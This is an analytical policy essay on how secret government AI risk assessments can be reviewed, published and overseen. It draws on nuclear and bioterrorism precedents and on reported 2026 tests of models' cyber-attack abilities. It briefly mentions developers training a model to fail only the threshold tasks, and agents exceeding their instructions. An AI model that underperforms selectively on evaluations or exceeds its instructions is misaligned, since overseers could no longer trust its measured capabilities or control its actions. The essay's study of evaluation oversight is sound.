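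A partner country's institute doesn't answer to the same ministers, so it has less reason to protect them. But allies share intelligence, so they also share mistakes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British agencies both believed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Both relied heavily on false claims that German intelligence had passed on from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball.

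Finally, a government can open its method to review and keep the data secret. Many more people can then check the method, but they can't tell whether the analysts followed it or put sensible numbers into it.

### The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study

Even a public assessment can be very hard to check. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance and consequences of accidents at American nuclear plants. The analysts drew event trees, which trace what might follow an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from a safety system's failure to its possible causes. They then combined the failure rates of the parts to estimate the chance of a meltdown.

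The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the final study in October 1975. Its press release put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, according to a policy statement later sent to Congress by the commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979). Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In 1977 the commission responded by appointing seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute.

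The reviewers had the whole study, nearly a foot thick, and spent a year hearing from the commission's staff, the industry and critics. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the basic method and called the study an honest, pioneering effort. They could not tell whether its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but were certain the stated margins of error were too narrow.

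One reason was that a single event can disable several safety systems at once. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a hundred, the chance of all three is one in a million. But that calculation is wrong if one fire can burn through the cables of all three systems. The reviewers doubted that the study had accounted for all such events.

They also found mistakes that an outsider could check. During a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, four pressure-relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours because they had run out of compressed air. The study treated the failure as a random event and calculated a 63% chance that it would have happened sooner. Lewis and colleagues compared this to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank and giving it a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next. The study also claimed that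 radioactive contamination of a river would stay well below the legal limit, but the reviewers calculated from the study's own numbers that it would be ten times over.

The commission's staff had already received more than 1,800 pages of comments on a draft of the study, but Lewis and colleagues found that the staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. One critic told Lewis's group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies his company had found in the draft remained in the final version. Critics also had little time and struggled to follow a calculation through the main report and its eleven appendices. Much of the country's expertise was in the reactor industry, "where there were surely some inhibitions".

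In January 1979 the commission accepted the findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the study's estimate of the overall risk unreliable. Hendrie told the staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the study, and to check which past decisions had relied on the study. Anyone who asked for the study in future would get the review with it. This unusually thorough correction was possible partly because the study was public.

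The review also had an unwelcome effect. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission quotes Tom Murley, who later ran its reactor office, saying the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff" who used such methods. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months after the decision. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which the study had identified as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Readers who dismissed the whole study because of its headline number would therefore have missed its more useful part, the detailed account of how accidents happen.

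The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff drafted a successor study in 1989, and the commission ordered a peer review because the study would help shape its policy on severe accidents.

The industry's own reviewers had found many of the same faults. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* lists two main disagreements between the Lewis group and the industry's research institute. One was whether the risk estimates were too low. The institute maintained that they were probably much too high, and at worst too low by a factor of less than four. It agreed with the Lewis group on most technical points and took the more favourable view of the number the public cared about, which is about what one would expect from competent reviewers with a stake in the result. The institute may also have been right, since the Lewis group did not claim to know which way the estimates were wrong.

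### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, which it classified as Secret. A contractor, Battelle, ranked 28 pathogens by combining computer models of an attack's consequences with experts' estimates of what terrorists might do. The ranking was supposed to guide spending on biodefence. The department asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the work.

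The committee examined the details of the assessment, interviewed the people who had led it and carried it out, and consulted experts who had not taken part. Five of its members wrote in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) that the committee unanimously found the assessment unsuitable for managing risk.

They mainly criticized the threat model. The analysts had used an event tree, much like the one in the reactor study, and had asked experts how likely terrorists were to choose each pathogen and target. But terrorists choose attacks for their effects, whereas reactor valves break regardless of the consequences. Parnell and colleagues argue that multiplying many small probabilities made every attack look negligible, but the analysts could still get the total risk by adding up the risks of all the possible attacks. A stronger objection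 is that attackers adapt, so the probabilities would change as soon as the government used the ranking to decide what to defend against.

The committee also objected to the models of how diseases would spread. These models required numbers that nobody had for any of the pathogens, even anthrax, and so gave an illusion of precision. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) adds that mathematical and statistical mistakes had corrupted some of the results.

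The Department of Homeland Security rejected much of this. *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), its response to the National Research Council, claims that only one of the alleged mathematical errors was real and that it had not affected the results. The department also pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", whereas its draft final report advised against using the assessment for decisions at all. The committee explained that it had received the full assessment only after issuing the interim report. The department replied that its records showed copies going to the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, and another member in October 2006, months before the interim report.

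Readers without a clearance can't settle the argument about the calculations, but they can judge the one about terrorists' choices, because the National Academies published an explanation of the method, including a diagram of the steps from the choice of pathogen to the consequences. The Department of Homeland Security's best reply was that intelligence analysts had taken terrorists' aims into account when they estimated the probabilities. It said that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had made the same point at a meeting, but that the draft omitted his view. The department also attached a letter from two researchers, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, who had polled other risk experts. It took their findings as evidence that specialists disagreed about how to model terrorists' choices.

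The department also raised a fair question about the reviewers' own interests. Parnell had proposed his own model as the solution and promoted it at conferences, so he had reason to prefer it even without a financial interest. To address this, a review committee could ask someone else to judge any remedy that one of its members has designed.

The department had a much more serious conflict of interest. Under its rules, the people who had produced the underlying material were the first to check the committee's draft for secrets before publication. They also used this check to send the committee their scientific objections. The committee still published a severe report, so the department evidently did not suppress the main criticisms. But the people whose work is under review should not have the first say over what the reviewers may publish. A separate security office could check for secrets,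 and the assessors could send factual corrections publicly.

After publication, the Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and well supported. It had already made some changes in its 2008 assessment and planned to study other models. Parnell and colleagues thought these changes did not answer the committee's criticisms, and they called for a standing panel of senior experts to guide the revisions and review later results. The office responsible for the Homeland Security assessment also wrote the rebuttal, whereas the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had accepted their reviewers' findings and given the staff orders.

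### Reviewing the method behind Britain's secret assessment

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment is a classified ranking of more than 130 dangers, from floods to terrorist attacks. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 edition. The Academy's report, *Building resilience*, describes how the reviewers consulted more than 130 people and organisations that contributed to the assessment or used it. They compared the assessment with practice in industry and tested their recommendations in workshops. Their task was to examine the method, so they did not check whether each estimate was right.

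For each danger, the responsible government department had written one "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimated its likelihood and impact. The Academy warned that different versions of the same danger could require different responses, and that a single scenario could hide the total risk. It had less confidence in estimates of malicious attacks than in those of dangers with a long record, such as floods. It also found several assumptions that the government might not have explained to the people doing the work, such as the idea that preparing for the worst case would also prepare the country for milder ones.

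Some of the problems came from secrecy. Security restrictions could separate the analysts who studied a threat from the people who would respond to an attack. They also limited who could see the results, and therefore who could help improve them. In the 2019 process, independent expert groups reviewed the work only at the end, after departments had chosen and scored their scenarios. The Academy wanted outside experts to take part throughout. It also asked the government to review the classification of the assessment and each of its parts, so that more people could contribute.

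The Academy made 13 recommendations, and the government adopted many of them for its 2021/22 assessment. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023) reports that the review also influenced changes to the 2023 edition. Reviewers can therefore change how officials make the secret estimates, even if they did not set out to check those estimates.

But the same review might not have found these problems in 2019. The Royal Academy of Engineering began its work almost a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, when weaknesses in Britain's preparations were already obvious. The public inquiry into the pandemic later found strategic flaws in how the government had assessed risks, as the Academy noted when it welcomed the government's progress since its review. AI assessors need to find the weaknesses in their method before a catastrophe happens.

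### Who could check the NSA?

The cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 has no comparable outside review. The Federation of American Scientists objects to letting the NSA's director both set and apply the standard, because no outside party with the right expertise would check for errors. Developers would be poor at catching errors too, because a company whose model the NSA had wrongly cleared would have little reason to complain, and a company that disagreed with an adverse decision could not read the benchmark to find the mistake.

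The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. It names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

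This would be a real improvement, but it would protect the assessors from developers better than from the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and it sponsors all four centers. The NSA, which is part of the department, sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing. The Federation considers the centers' existing relationships with the agencies an advantage, and they would certainly help the work start quickly. But a center that depends on the NSA for its contract is in much the same position as an auditor that depends on a developer. It would be safer to use a center with a sponsor outside the Defense Department, such as one of the Energy Department's laboratories, or at least to let someone else choose the reviewers.

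If the centers were told only to apply the NSA's benchmark to each model, they could catch a scoring mistake but not a badly chosen benchmark. They would also need permission to question the threat model and the threshold. The Federation admits that another assessor would take time and money. But reviewers could do much of the work, such as examining the benchmark, before a model arrived, without using up any of the developer's 30 days.

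### Joint tests and the International AI Safety Report

Britain and the United States each had an institute test OpenAI's o1 before its release, and the institutes published their results in December 2024. The American institute found that o1 solved more of its cyber challenges than any earlier model in the comparison. The British institute used a different set, including private challenges, and found that o1 did worse than the best earlier model at one level of difficulty. Someone who saw only one set of results could easily have misjudged how much o1 improved on earlier models.

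Joint tests can show that a finding depends on the choice of questions, but both institutes relied on the developer for access, so neither could check what the developer had withheld from both. Joint tests are also not a review of the NSA's secret standard. GCHQ, the NSA's closest British partner, could probably get access to that standard more easily than a civilian institute could. But the two agencies have shared intelligence since the 1940s, and GCHQ might also share the NSA's assumptions.

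The International AI Safety Report relies on open review instead. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads about a hundred experts who summarise published research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts. Developers and civil-society groups could also comment, but the writers kept control of the content. Readers can look up the sources and dispute the conclusions, which critics of the Reactor Safety Study often found almost impossible.

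This kind of review gives cleared reviewers something to compare a secret assessment with, though it can't test a secret cyber benchmark or intelligence about a particular terrorist group. If the NSA considered a danger much smaller than the public evidence suggested, the reviewers could ask which secret facts explained the difference. If nobody could point to any, the secret assessment would probably be wrong.

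### When reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of the serious errors in an assessment. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20% of the errors lie in a blind spot that the reviewers share, perhaps because they learned the same methods in the same laboratory. Each still misses 30% overall, so each must miss one in eight of the remaining errors. The share that both miss is:

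0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

| Reviewers | Errors that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One expert | 30% |
| Two experts with unrelated mistakes | 9% |
| Two experts with the shared blind spot | 21% |
| Five experts with the shared blind spot | 20% |
| One expert and a weaker reviewer, who misses 50% for unrelated reasons | 15% |

Adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because they all miss the same errors. A much weaker reviewer from a different background helps more. In this example, an outsider who catches only a third of the errors is a better second reviewer than another expert of the same kind.

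The shared blind spot also makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. Out of 100 errors, two experts with unrelated mistakes would both find the same 49, while two with the shared blind spot would both find the same 61 or so. An official comparing their reports would see more agreement in the second case, even though the two experts together had missed more than twice as many errors.

A small pool of cleared AI experts is likely to share the same blind spots. American clearances generally require citizenship, which excludes many of the country's AI researchers, and the background checks can take months. Many of those who remain have worked for developers, intelligence agencies or the national laboratories. Even three reviewers from rival developers could all trust the same kind of safety test because their companies all used it.

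A panel could include a few people with industry ties, disclose those ties, and give the remaining clearances to people from other fields, such as a criminologist or an engineer who investigates accidents. Statisticians could review the method without a clearance. The Lewis group would have benefited from more variety. None of its members had professional expertise in human error, one of the causes of the accident at Three Mile Island, so they relied heavily on outside advice about it.

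An agency could also test candidates for shared blind spots before choosing a panel. It could plant serious errors in an old assessment, have each candidate review it alone, and avoid picking people who all missed the same errors.

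## What does secrecy cost, and how much can be published?

A finding that a model can break into a hospital's network would help both the hospital and an attacker. A government can publish such a finding, keep it secret or release part of it.

### Reasons to keep results secret

A detailed report could tell an attacker which model to use, what to use it for and how to get past its safeguards. Publishing one is most dangerous before the developer has fixed a flaw or released the model. Once a model is on sale, criminals can test it themselves, so hiding the result mainly delays them. Software researchers often give a company a deadline to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. But a deadline doesn't help much with a dangerous open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

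Publishing the questions can also ruin a test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test instead of the skill. Scale kept the data for its chemistry test away from the models but disclosed that the test has 600 questions and that the best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST also opened a testbed in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data.

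CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some idea of how useful private test questions are. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 14 points below Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a public software test and 38 points below it on a private test that CAISI had written. The gap could be wider on the private test because GLM-5.2 had trained on the public questions, or because the private test was harder.

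A developer that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it, much as Gujarat's auditors reported most of their readings as just under the legal limit. The developer might do this by making the model less capable of hacking, which would be good, or by training it to fail only the tasks that count toward the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to train the model to fail selectively, but it also lets officials change the threshold without outsiders noticing.

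Developers share more when they trust the government with their trade secrets. If rivals could read everything CAISI learned, developers would have good reason to stop lending it models with reduced safeguards. Aviation suggests that confidentiality can work well. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have sent NASA well over a million confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA removes identifying details and makes many of the reports public, so others can still learn from them.

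### The June instruction to CAISI

On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story. The instruction reportedly came amid growing concern that advanced models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

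Besides security, a contest over who would do the testing may have motivated the pause. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the instruction. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that many agencies were helping to carry out the president's AI agenda. Members of Congress later wrote letters about the halt, but they cited press reports, so the letters don't independently confirm it. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had not responded to specific questions about the centre. CAISI probably did receive some instruction, but outsiders don't know its exact scope.

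Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

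On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, complained in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The president's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study these and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also asked why CAISI had been blocked from publishing reports, why it had lost two directors, and why it had removed documentation of its testing agreements. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements without explanation.

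Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. Neither he nor Budd appears to have made a reply public.

### What CAISI published before and after June

CAISI had published little about American models even before the reported halt. NIST lists guidance on testing methods, research on AI agents and a few reports on named models. CAISI's predecessor published joint reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The main model reports after that covered Chinese models: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, so it evidently kept most results private without being ordered to.

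CAISI continued to publish some work after June. In July it released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2. The report is dated 8 July, but CAISI must have finished editing it on 17 July or later, because it cites Z.ai's stock-market value on that day. For comparison, an appendix gives detailed scores for Mythos Preview, an American model that had alarmed officials. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

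Khanna's narrower complaint is true of this report, which has sections on capabilities, cyber skills, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but none on censorship or propaganda.

Khanna's letter also cited the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, planned to release its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that an attack needs 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

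In October CAISI, together with the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the last is to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comments on a draft about measuring how much models help their users. The Associated Press's description of the centre as having stopped publishing research is therefore too broad.

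The published reports are hard to reconcile with a simple rule against releasing information that helps attackers. The Kimi K3 assessment disclosed that the model could carry out a network attack, and the public would soon be able to download it. The innocent explanation is that CAISI owes Moonshot no confidentiality. Another is that the reports suited the administration because they found that Chinese models were behind American ones, and the public record fits both explanations.

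### Mistakes that nobody can catch

Two of CAISI's public reports give slightly different scores for the same model on the same test, which measures the ability to turn flaws into attacks. The GLM-5.2 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.9 points. The Kimi K3 assessment, about two weeks later, gives it 24%. The testers may have had a good reason, such as a different setup, but the later assessment doesn't explain the change. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that Kimi K3 is better. But because the reports are public, anyone can notice the discrepancy and ask about it, whereas only officials could have noticed it if the reports were secret.

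CAISI's own draft guidance emphasises transparent and reproducible results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that the draft advises evaluators to document what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results. Officials could follow this advice in secret, but the public would have to trust that they had.

### Buyers, defenders and other countries

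The Associated Press compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results officials share with the public. A hospital choosing between two AI models has no comparable public results to consult. Federal agencies are better placed, because CAISI agreed in 2026 to help the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, evaluate models for them. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that a spokesman did not respond when asked whether those assessments would be public.

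Critical-infrastructure operators have a more urgent need, because they may have to defend against a model they never bought. The June order lets developers give "trusted partners" early access, but an operator outside that group may not know that it should repair its systems quickly.

The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text and the partners' names in August 2026. It sued on 1 September, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026) reproduces some of these pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), officials withheld another 30 records in full on 30 October, including the seven-page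 framework and 28 messages to AI companies that identified trusted partners.

The government cited national security and, for the messages, commercial confidentiality, because the partners' names came from developers' customer lists. Confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding the names, which could also give hackers a list of targets. It is harder to believe that seven pages about a voluntary scheme contain nothing that officials could safely release. A White House spokesperson said that being unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

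Other governments may have to repeat the tests themselves, because Hickok expects very few of them to trust the NSA to certify models for their use, and a secret certificate would give them little to check. The computing need not cost much. UK AISI and CAISI allow a model up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, for each attempt on the simulated network. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts would cost at most $10,000. But a smaller country would also have to build the network and persuade a developer to switch off the model's safeguards.

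If officials say "we have assessed the model" whether the result is good, bad or worthless, the public learns nothing about the model from that statement.

### What UK AISI disclosed about Mythos

UK AISI published results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only a limited group of organisations could use it, and followed them with results for a newer version in May. It disclosed that:

- the April version solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges;
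- the April version completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and reached 22 steps on average;
- the newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten.

UK AISI also explained that its test networks had no active defenders, so the results did not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company. UK AISI reminded organisations to install security updates, control access and keep good logs. It did not publish its private challenges or the full records of what the model did. The two publications covered cyber skills and did not report results on biological or chemical weapons.

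This could show defenders that attacks were becoming easier without showing attackers how to carry one out. The institute has also become more open over time. In May 2024 it published results for five models but identified them only by colours. In July 2026 it released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills, and found that the gap had shrunk that year, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

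Britain's practice is good evidence that a government can publish useful cyber results without giving away its tests. It is weaker evidence that ministers would allow the publication of results that embarrassed them. The British government risks little embarrassment from a worrying finding about Mythos, an American model, just as the American government risks little from a critical report on a Chinese model. UK AISI also publishes at its own discretion, and a future minister could tell it to stop.

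### The Moynihan Commission

Officials tend to keep too much secret even when they have nothing to hide. The classic argument for this view is in the unanimous 1997 report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress set up in 1994 under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. The report described secrecy as a form of government regulation that determines what people may know. The government has to publish ordinary regulations because they govern what people may do, but people often can't find out that a secrecy restriction exists.

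Officials have a reason to overclassify, because releasing a damaging secret can end a career, while classifying a harmless document usually goes unpunished. The government counted roughly 400,000 new Top Secret classification decisions in 1995. The commission argued that so much secrecy makes real secrets harder to protect, because people stop taking the markings seriously. It wanted officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure before classifying anything. It also proposed a law that would declassify most information after ten years, but Congress did not pass it.

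Moynihan's favourite example was Venona, an American project that deciphered Soviet intelligence messages from the 1940s and identified many spies. He argued that army officers had kept it even from President Truman, though historians dispute how much Truman knew. Soviet agents had told Moscow about the project by 1949. The American government kept the project secret until 1995, so for more than four decades it was hiding the evidence mostly from its own citizens.

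Ten years would be far too long to keep most AI test results secret. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete UK AISI's 32-step attack, in April 2026, and by late July Kimi K3 had done it once in ten attempts. After that, hiding Mythos's April result would have kept very little from attackers. A government could therefore keep a model's general abilities secret only until a freely downloadable model matches them. Nuclear weapon designs, by contrast, can remain dangerous for decades.

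### One finding in three versions

Suppose testers want to know whether a hypothetical model, H, could help someone who has already broken into a water company's office computers take control of its pumps. H succeeds in 9 of 30 attempts with its safeguards off and in 2 of 30 with them on. Every success exploits a flaw in the same remote-maintenance software. An informant has also told an intelligence agency that a criminal gang is looking for a way into water companies.

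The public version could read:

> H took control of simulated water pumps in 9 of 30 attempts with its safeguards off, and in 2 of 30 with them on. The best earlier model succeeded in 1 of 30 with its safeguards off. Our simulated company had no security staff, so a real attack would be harder. We think there is about a 70% chance that H would substantially help a moderately skilled criminal. Every success used a flaw in one commercial product, which we will name once its maker has released a fix, or in 90 days at the latest.

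Water companies would receive the same text, with an addition:

> The flaw is in versions 4 and 5 of the maintenance software named in the attached notice. Until you can install a fix, disconnect the software from your office network and reconnect it only when an engineer needs it. Search your logs for maintenance sessions outside working hours and report any to us. Please treat this as urgent.

Cleared readers would get both texts and the rest of the evidence:

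> We attach the full record of every attempt, H's score against the secret threshold, and the informant's report with our view of its reliability. Because of the informant's report, we now estimate a 25% chance that a gang will attempt such an attack this year, up from 10%. Our 70% estimate of how much H would help has not changed.

The public version leaves out the threat estimate but doesn't contradict it. All three versions give the same verdict on the model, and a reviewer with security clearance could confirm this for readers without it. If the secret version put the chance of substantial help at 90%, the public version would be misleading, even if every sentence about the tests were true.

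The version for water companies won't stay secret for long, so it mainly gives them a head start. If 2,000 people receive it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. The assessor should assume that the gang will read it, and leave out any mention of the informant and the steps of the attack. Even asking the companies to act urgently could make the gang suspect an informant.

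Publishing the actual counts also makes it harder to overstate the model's safety. The developer could truthfully say that its safeguards cut successful attacks by more than three-quarters. But if 2 in 30 attempts still succeed, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

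## To whom should the assessors answer?

A minister who can dismiss the head of an assessor can punish it for an unwelcome finding. But if nobody can dismiss the head, an assessor that wastes money, tests badly or exaggerates dangers to win a bigger budget may carry on for years. Politicians are more likely to listen to an assessor that works close to them, but they can also more easily overrule it or use it for their own purposes.

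Some of this tension disappears if the assessor has to account for how it works but not for what it concludes. Legislators can ask a national audit office how it spent its money and whether it followed its own methods, but they can't rewrite its reports. This arrangement is harder to set up for secret assessments, because people who can't read a finding can't judge whether the work supports it.

### Overseers who can't see the evidence

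Ministers can call for results, replace the people in charge and defend the outcome before the legislature. But they also help decide what stays secret. A minister who had welcomed a model's release could later withhold an alarming assessment of it on grounds of national security, and few people would know enough to object. Ministers also lack direct access to some results. The US commerce secretary is responsible for CAISI but has no authority over the NSA, so he depends on another department to learn how a model scored on the secret cyber benchmark.

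Legislative committees can hold hearings, demand documents and cut budgets. In Congress, the science committees oversee NIST, while the intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can see its classified information. But that access may not help them much. After a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he felt unable to evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff or counsel. A legislator who had to review the logs of a cyber test alone would have the same trouble.

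Auditors and inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, have skilled staff who could check whether the testers kept proper records, or whether a public summary matched the secret finding, without repeating the tests. However, the defense secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general if it touches on intelligence matters and disclosure would threaten national security, though he must then explain why to Congress. Presidents can also dismiss most of the important inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

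Courts mostly review what a government does with an assessment, and they are reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. The government can also refuse to produce evidence that it considers a state secret. The Supreme Court confirmed this privilege in 1953, when it let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. After the report was declassified decades later, readers found evidence of poor maintenance but very little about the secret equipment on board.

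Freedom-of-information laws exempt classified records and many commercial secrets, as the dispute over the White House framework in the previous section showed. They also cover only records that exist, so if an official telephones a tester to ask for a softer summary, there may be nothing to request. The American law does not cover some parts of the White House, including the National Security Council's staff.

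Finally, a government could let the developer contest a finding. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up its wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but not the classified evidence. An AI developer might therefore be unable to dispute the most important evidence if it was classified. Britain sometimes uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearances who represent someone in secret hearings but generally can't discuss the secret evidence with them.

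A right to contest findings also needs limits. Developers could use appeals to delay action, and they would appeal only findings that were too harsh. A reasonable compromise would give the developer a few days to submit factual corrections and attach its objections to the final report, but no power to change the report.

### CAISI's leadership since April

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as CAISI's director. Transformer reports that the White House did so partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, his former employer. His work at Anthropic created a conflict of interest, but CAISI could have kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models.

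His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also became acting director of CAISI, which still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News. By then the White House had set up the informal reporting arrangement that two former officials described to the Associated Press.

Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The second argument is a serious one, because an assessor is not much use if nobody in power listens to it. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, which probably helps the institute's findings reach people who can act on them.

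The hope of more money is a less convincing reason. Congress sets CAISI's budget, and the White House was already supportive. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The informality is a problem under either reading. A formal reporting line could require that the White House and the commerce secretary receive each finding at the same time and that neither edit it. Under an informal one, staff have to guess which requests they may refuse, having seen how quickly a director can lose the job.

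### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after six technology companies signed the White House accord, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times names three vice chairs from the group's reported charter:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
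- Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The outside participants include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the president's AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The charter also proposes examining whether developers should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a duty would give assessors some of the incident records they lack.

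Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. When Trump announced it, he did not mention any role for it in enforcing the accord (El Cronista, *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*).

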